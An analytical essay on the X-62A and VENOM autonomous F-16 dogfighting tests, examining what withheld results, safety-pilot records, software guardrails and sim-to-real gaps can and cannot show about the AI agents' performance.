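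The test pilot Bill Gray disagrees, saying in Kohler's announcement that "every lesson" from the X-62A flights applies to "every task you could give to an autonomous system". Lockheed's engineers also treated their 2020 agent as a starting point.

Whether Gray is right depends on the kind of lesson. Lessons about how to test AI in the air, which he was mainly talking about, do seem to carry over. AFRL reports that in December 2022 engineers could replace a dogfighting agent on the X-62A with a long-range one in minutes, and that pilots several times tested both kinds within hours of each other. The same safety system covered both.

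To test whether dogfighting skill carries over to combat beyond visual range, researchers could train one agent on dogfights, leave an identical agent without that training, and then give both the same amount of long-range practice. If the dogfighter learned faster or won more often, that would show the skill had carried over. A simpler check would be whether the agents that do best in dogfights also do best at long range. The public accounts of the program report neither comparison. Dogfight training could even make an agent worse at long range. Heron's agent learned to charge at its opponent, which may be a terrible habit against an aircraft with long-range missiles.

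### From dogfights to longer ranges

DARPA started work on longer-range combat without waiting for such evidence. DefenseScoop's *DARPA calling for AI reinforcements to bolster US air combat capability* (2022) reports that in November 2022 the agency asked for proposals for a follow-on program, AI Reinforcements (AIR), to develop agents for "live, multi-ship, beyond visual range" missions. This was less than two weeks before AI agents first flew the X-62A. DARPA clearly planned to go beyond dogfighting, which counts somewhat against the charge that the dogfights were theater. DARPA's *AIR*, the program's official page, says that the agents will fly first on crewed F-16s and then on an uncrewed combat aircraft.

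The F-16s come from a joint project with the Air Force called VENOM, short for Viper Experimentation and Next-generation Operations Model ("Viper" is the pilots' name for the F-16). Companies working under ACE built a kit that lets a pilot switch between human and AI control without changing the jet's core software. The modified jets began check flights in June 2026, and an AI agent took control about a month later (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s*).

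Aerospace America reports that on the first AI flight, a test pilot took off, handed control to the agent and took it back to land. Brig. Gen. James Valpiani, who then managed AIR, said that VENOM agents must use the same sensors as the operational fleet, while those on the X-62A had "perfect" information. The X-62A's infrared intercepts three months earlier were an exception because they used a live sensor. Valpiani also described a training sequence much like a human pilot's, in which agents will start with dogfights, move to one-on-one fights at growing distances, and then fly with wingmen, first two against two and later four against four. A new human pilot takes perhaps one or two years to become proficient at four against four.

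So far, the agents have done most of this only in simulation. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Autonomous F-16 program advances with modifications, simulations* describes simulated fights that began in 2024 and have progressed from one against one to two against two, within and beyond visual range.

| Type of fight | In simulation | In a real aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| One against one, within visual range | AlphaDogfight Trials; VENOM simulations | X-62A against a human-flown F-16 (2023) |
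| One against one, beyond visual range | VENOM simulations | X-62A against a simulated opponent (2022); planned for VENOM |
| Two against two | VENOM simulations | Planned for VENOM |
| Four against four | No public report | Planned for VENOM |

In September 2026, Aviation Week was still describing combat beyond visual range as the next step. Lt. Col. Patrick Highland, who took over AIR from Valpiani, said in Shephard's *AI-controlled F-16s advance towards autonomous multi-aircraft operations in US* that the plan is to move from single aircraft to several at once. If the agents do well at long range, DARPA will have a much better answer to Bassler and Cummings. But it won't know whether the dogfights helped unless it can compare those agents with some that skipped dogfighting.

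## What the X-62A flights can show when the results are withheld

As of December 2026, DARPA and the Air Force do not appear to have published a score for the September 2023 dogfights. Reporters asked for one at a briefing on April 19, 2024, where Hefron spoke for DARPA and Valpiani for the test pilot school. Valpiani declined to name a winner, citing "national security reasons", according to The War Zone's *Next Big Challenge For AI Dogfighting Is Keeping Track Of Enemies*. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Hefron also declined, because of classification.

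Valpiani and Hefron both commented in general terms. Valpiani said the agents "performed well in general", according to Breaking Defense, and Hefron said that asking who won "doesn't necessarily capture the nuance of the testing". Hefron's comment is milder than Bill Gray's remark about missing the point, and Hefron did not say the score was irrelevant.

### What the silence implies

Withholding the results doesn't show whether the AI won or lost. DARPA broadcast the simulated match in 2020 and publicized the 5–0 score, so a critic can reasonably argue that it would also have announced a win in a real jet. An admirer of the program can argue just as easily that the AI won, since governments classify capabilities that work and have less reason to protect a failure.

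Both arguments assume that officials would treat a win and a loss differently. If they would have withheld the result either way, their silence is not evidence of either outcome. To use invented numbers, if a win and a loss were equally likely beforehand, and officials would withhold a loss 95% of the time and a win 80% of the time, their silence would raise the probability of a loss from 50% to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.80), or about 54%.

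Officials had reason to withhold the win rate whether it was high or low, because a foreign air force could use it to judge how hard the American agents were to beat. The 2020 match is a poor guide to whether officials would have published a good result, because DARPA had set it up as a public contest. The phrase "performed well in general" is also little help in estimating the win rate, since it could describe an agent that won nearly all its fights or one that obeyed the rules and narrowly lost most of them.

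There may also be no single result to withhold. Defense News reports that the pilots aboard the X-62A switched between agents to compare them, so one agent could have won most of its fights while another lost.

### The accounts from May 2024

Frank Kendall, then the Air Force secretary, rode in the X-62A on May 2, 2024. Copp, who covered the flight for the Associated Press, wrote that some versions of the AI were "already beating human pilots in air-to-air combat". Copp did not attribute this claim to anyone, give the number of fights or the starting positions, or identify the versions that won. It is also unclear from the report whether they won in the jet or in a simulator, where agents had been beating pilots since 2020.

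Few other reporters could have supplied the missing information. The Air Force let the Associated Press and NBC watch the flight on condition that they report nothing until it was over. A spokeswoman told The Washington Times that the Air Force would block the paper from covering it.

Kendall's own comparison is better evidence because he was in the front seat. DefenseScoop's *Air Force's Kendall* (2024) quotes him at a conference six days later: "He was very good. It was roughly an even fight." The opposing pilot had "two or three thousand hours of experience". Kendall experienced "about 10 or a dozen" situations with three versions of the agent, pressing a button on his stick to start the automation. He added that the technology was "not quite ready yet".

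Kendall's remark is credible partly because it is modest. He strongly supported AI aircraft, and the Air Force was planning to spend billions of dollars on them, so he had good reason to announce a win if he had seen one. But the remark is still a passenger's impression of fights against one pilot, and it includes no tally. A dozen fights would be roughly even whether the two sides traded kills or neither got a shot. Kendall also didn't say which side began each fight with an advantage, or whether the three versions did equally well.

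Some retellings made Kendall's remark stronger. He predicted that against a less experienced pilot the automation "would have performed better". Defense One's *AI-powered F-16 impresses ride-along SECAF in dogfight* (2024) reports him as saying that the human would have lost. Sandboxx's *The Air Force’s dogfighting AI is already roughly equal in skill* ranks the AI with "some of the nation's most experienced and capable aviators", partly because only about 300 pilots have ever passed 3,000 hours in the F-16. But Kendall's figure was loose and started at 2,000 hours, and flying hours measure experience, not skill in a dogfight.

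*Inside the AI-Enabled Pilot that Flew Air Force Secretary Kendall* (Easley, 2024) identifies the agent as Shield AI's and describes it as a direct descendant of Heron's 2020 winner. So the same line of software went from winning 5–0 in a simulator to "roughly even" in the air. Nobody can tell how much of that difference came from the move to a real jet, as a critic might argue, because the human pilot, the weapons and the safety rules also changed.

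### How much a score would settle

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the Air Force announced the X-62A had won 7 out of 10 fights. If the fights were independent and equally hard, the 95% confidence interval for the agent's long-run win rate would run from about 35% to 93%. With 70 wins in 100, it would still run from about 60% to 79%.

The real fights varied in difficulty because some began with one side at a disadvantage. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, written by one of the company's engineers, gives the standards for judging whether an agent was ready for live flight. It was expected to kill its opponent in more than 90% of offensive matches and to die in fewer than 10% of defensive ones. These are targets, not results, but they show that what counts as success depends on the starting position, since an agent that starts with an F-16 behind it does well just to survive.

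A total over all the fights therefore depends heavily on the mix of starts. A hypothetical agent that gets a kill in 90% of its offensive starts, 50% of neutral starts and 10% of defensive starts would average 6.6 kills over ten fights if six starts were offensive, two neutral and two defensive. The same agent would average 3.4 if two were offensive, two neutral and six defensive.

Changes to the software make a total even harder to interpret. According to Defense One, Valpiani told reporters that the crew could switch between versions of the same agent in the air, between sets of fights. The War Zone reports that the team also reprogrammed the agents almost daily during the test periods. This is a good way to develop software, but it leaves few fights for each version. If three versions shared a dozen fights equally, and one won all four of its fights, the interval for its win rate would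 still run from about 40% to 100%.

More flying would narrow these ranges. Copp reported only about two dozen flights like the first dogfight by May 2024. If mock dogfights are now routine, as Aviation Week reported in September 2026, the program should have much more data. For the results to be useful to outsiders, the program would have to publish them separately for each version and each type of start.

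### What the other test conditions rule out

Even a full set of results would describe practice dogfights, because the jets fired no weapons. Johns Hopkins APL developed simulated weapons for the tests, and kills were calculated by a computer model. Human pilots also train with simulated kills, so using them doesn't make a comparison with a human unfair. But a kill rate is only as realistic as the weapons model, which, unlike the gun formula from 2020, does not seem to be public.

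The safety rules changed the fight more. According to Shield AI, the conditions for stopping a fight included dropping below 10,000 feet or coming within 1,000 feet of another aircraft. The 1,000-foot limit ruled out the very close head-on passes that had worked for Heron's agent in 2020. Because of the 10,000-foot limit, the flights also cannot show how an agent would fight close to the ground.

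Another limit was that the X-62A, itself an F-16, fought other F-16s. Valpiani gave familiarity with the tactics as a reason for choosing the problem: "When it's F-16 versus F-16, we understand the tactics." That makes it easier to notice when an agent does something strange. But tactics that work against an F-16 might fail against an opponent that turns more tightly or accelerates faster, and the flights provide no evidence either way. Search (2025), in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning*, expects air combat to present agents with far more varied inputs and tasks than ACE did.

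The safety pilots are the most important constraint, because the program's main claim rests partly on their not intervening. Kohler reports that they never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights. This is good evidence that dangerous failures were not common, but it cannot show that they were very rare. When something happens zero times in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its rate is roughly 3/n. If there had been 100 engagements, the true rate at which the agents needed rescuing could still have been as high as 3%.

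An official in DARPA's video says that there were "no violations of the training rules" in the test campaign. But the software also had what The War Zone calls "safety trips", which were meant to keep the jet within its flight limits and prevent collisions and improper use of weapons. The officials did not say how often these took effect, so it is unclear how much the jet's compliance depended on them and how much on what the agents had learned.

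Later tests on the same jet show how much that other software can do. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a filter that blends the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller to keep the aircraft within set limits. In flights between September 9 and 20, 2024, it passed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately pushed against the limits. A human was flying, and nothing suggests that the 2023 dogfights used this filter. Still, if software can keep a jet within the rules while its pilot is trying to break them, the jet's compliance is weak evidence about the pilot, whether human or AI.

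### The case for judging the flights on safety

The program's reply, which is stronger than it may sound, is that it was testing something else and succeeded. In Defense News, Hefron says that the work is "not primarily about dogfighting" and that the main lesson of September 2023 was that the team could do it safely and effectively.

Kohler explains that before these flights, high risk and the lack of independent control had kept machine learning out of safety-critical aircraft systems. Dogfighting is dangerous even for human pilots, and Valpiani cited dozens of midair collisions among F-16s and F/A-18s over the past few decades. The agents that won in simulation in 2020 had not been trained to follow safety rules, or even to avoid overstressing the aircraft. Three years later, their successors flew head-on passes against a crewed jet for two weeks without a safety pilot taking over, which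 would be an achievement regardless of who won the fights.

A losing agent might even have been a good test of the method. In Prince's *The AI Test Force*, Valpiani says that the X-62A lets testers try "very low-maturity software solutions that may perform poorly" without putting the crew or the aircraft at real risk. If the purpose is to find faults in immature software, a poor early score is no embarrassment. It may also be out of date by the next day, once the engineers have changed the agent.

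The flights also revealed a sim-to-real gap, the difference between an agent's behavior in simulation and in a real aircraft, which more simulation would not have shown. After the first flights, in December 2022, Hefron said in DARPA's announcement that there had been no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". In 2024, Valpiani told reporters that there had been "many deviations", even though the agents had very good data on the other aircraft. Testers had deliberately supplied that data so that they could study one difficulty at a time. Much of the gap therefore probably came from something other than the difficulty of seeing the opponent, such as the way the real jet responded to commands.

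Shield AI gives the clearest example. On early flights, pilots noticed that the agent was too aggressive when closing in for a gunshot. They suggested a rule of thumb linking its closing speed to the remaining distance, and engineers added this as a constraint in training. The company reports immediate improvements in precision and safety on later flights, but gives no figures. Charging at the opponent had worked very well for Heron's agent in 2020, and a simulator that rewards this tactic can't show that it is a bad idea in a real jet.

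Participants in a later project, Have Remy, also judged success by how well agents moved from simulation to flight. In 2025, test pilot students and Lockheed Martin trained agents to evade simulated missiles, then flew at least five of them on the X-62A over about half a dozen flights. Aerospace America reports that the participants were not testing whether the agents evaded every missile, since in some scenarios no aircraft could have. On one flight, an agent banked right and pushed the nose down to turn left, which lifted the crew out of their seats. The participants agreed that the agents had moved to flight successfully. As with the dogfights, outsiders have no measurements to check that judgment against.

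### Whether compliance is enough

The main weakness in the program's reply is that Valpiani's definition of trust required agents to achieve their objectives in the fight as well as comply with the norms. An agent that flew gently away from every opponent would comply with the norms but achieve nothing in the fight. The safety record therefore covers only half of what the program means by trust, and the results that would cover the other half are withheld. Hefron's claim that the tests were done "safely" has public support, at least from official statements. The public evidence that they were done "effectively" is the phrase "performed well" and Kendall's account of an even fight.

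An agent's compliance in a supervised test is also limited evidence of how it would behave in combat. Hefron made a similar point about self-driving cars, saying that one might perform well on a closed track and then fail in downtown San Francisco. In Prince, Valpiani says that machine learning software can produce completely different outcomes when given the same task twice, and that it needs more testing in a safe setting before anyone can be certain of it in "less controlled environments".

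Some of the norms would also change in a war. An enemy could exploit an agent that refused to go below 10,000 feet. Engineers could remove the limit, but they would then need to find out how the agent behaves without it. Norms about whom to shoot at are harder. The tests covered some of this, since DARPA's requirements included clear avenues of fire, according to DefenseScoop. But the opponent was a designated F-16 in a planned exercise, so the agent did not have to work out whether it was an enemy.

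After about an hour in the jet, Kendall told Copp that he would trust the AI to decide whether to launch weapons in war, though he also said that humans would always have oversight. His flight gave him good reason to think that the agent could maneuver well against an experienced pilot, but almost no evidence about its decisions to launch, because the weapons were simulated and the target was never in doubt.

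Outsiders can't properly check the safety claim either. They would need to know how many engagements there were, how often the software limits took effect, and how close the agents came to breaking a rule. These figures would probably reveal less about tactics than a win rate would, though the Air Force may see a risk in them that isn't obvious to outsiders. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* gives the number of test points, the dates and the method, which shows that some X-62A test results can be published.

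Almost no one can repeat the flights independently. Search estimates that ACE took tens of millions of dollars, several years and hundreds of experts. In response, he wrote Tunnel, a free training environment in fewer than 300 lines of code, in which an agent with the flight dynamics of an F-16 has to fly down a narrow passage about 1.5 nautical miles long. Researchers outside the program can use it to study how agents learn to control a fighter, but they would still need data from the jet to measure the sim-to-real gap.
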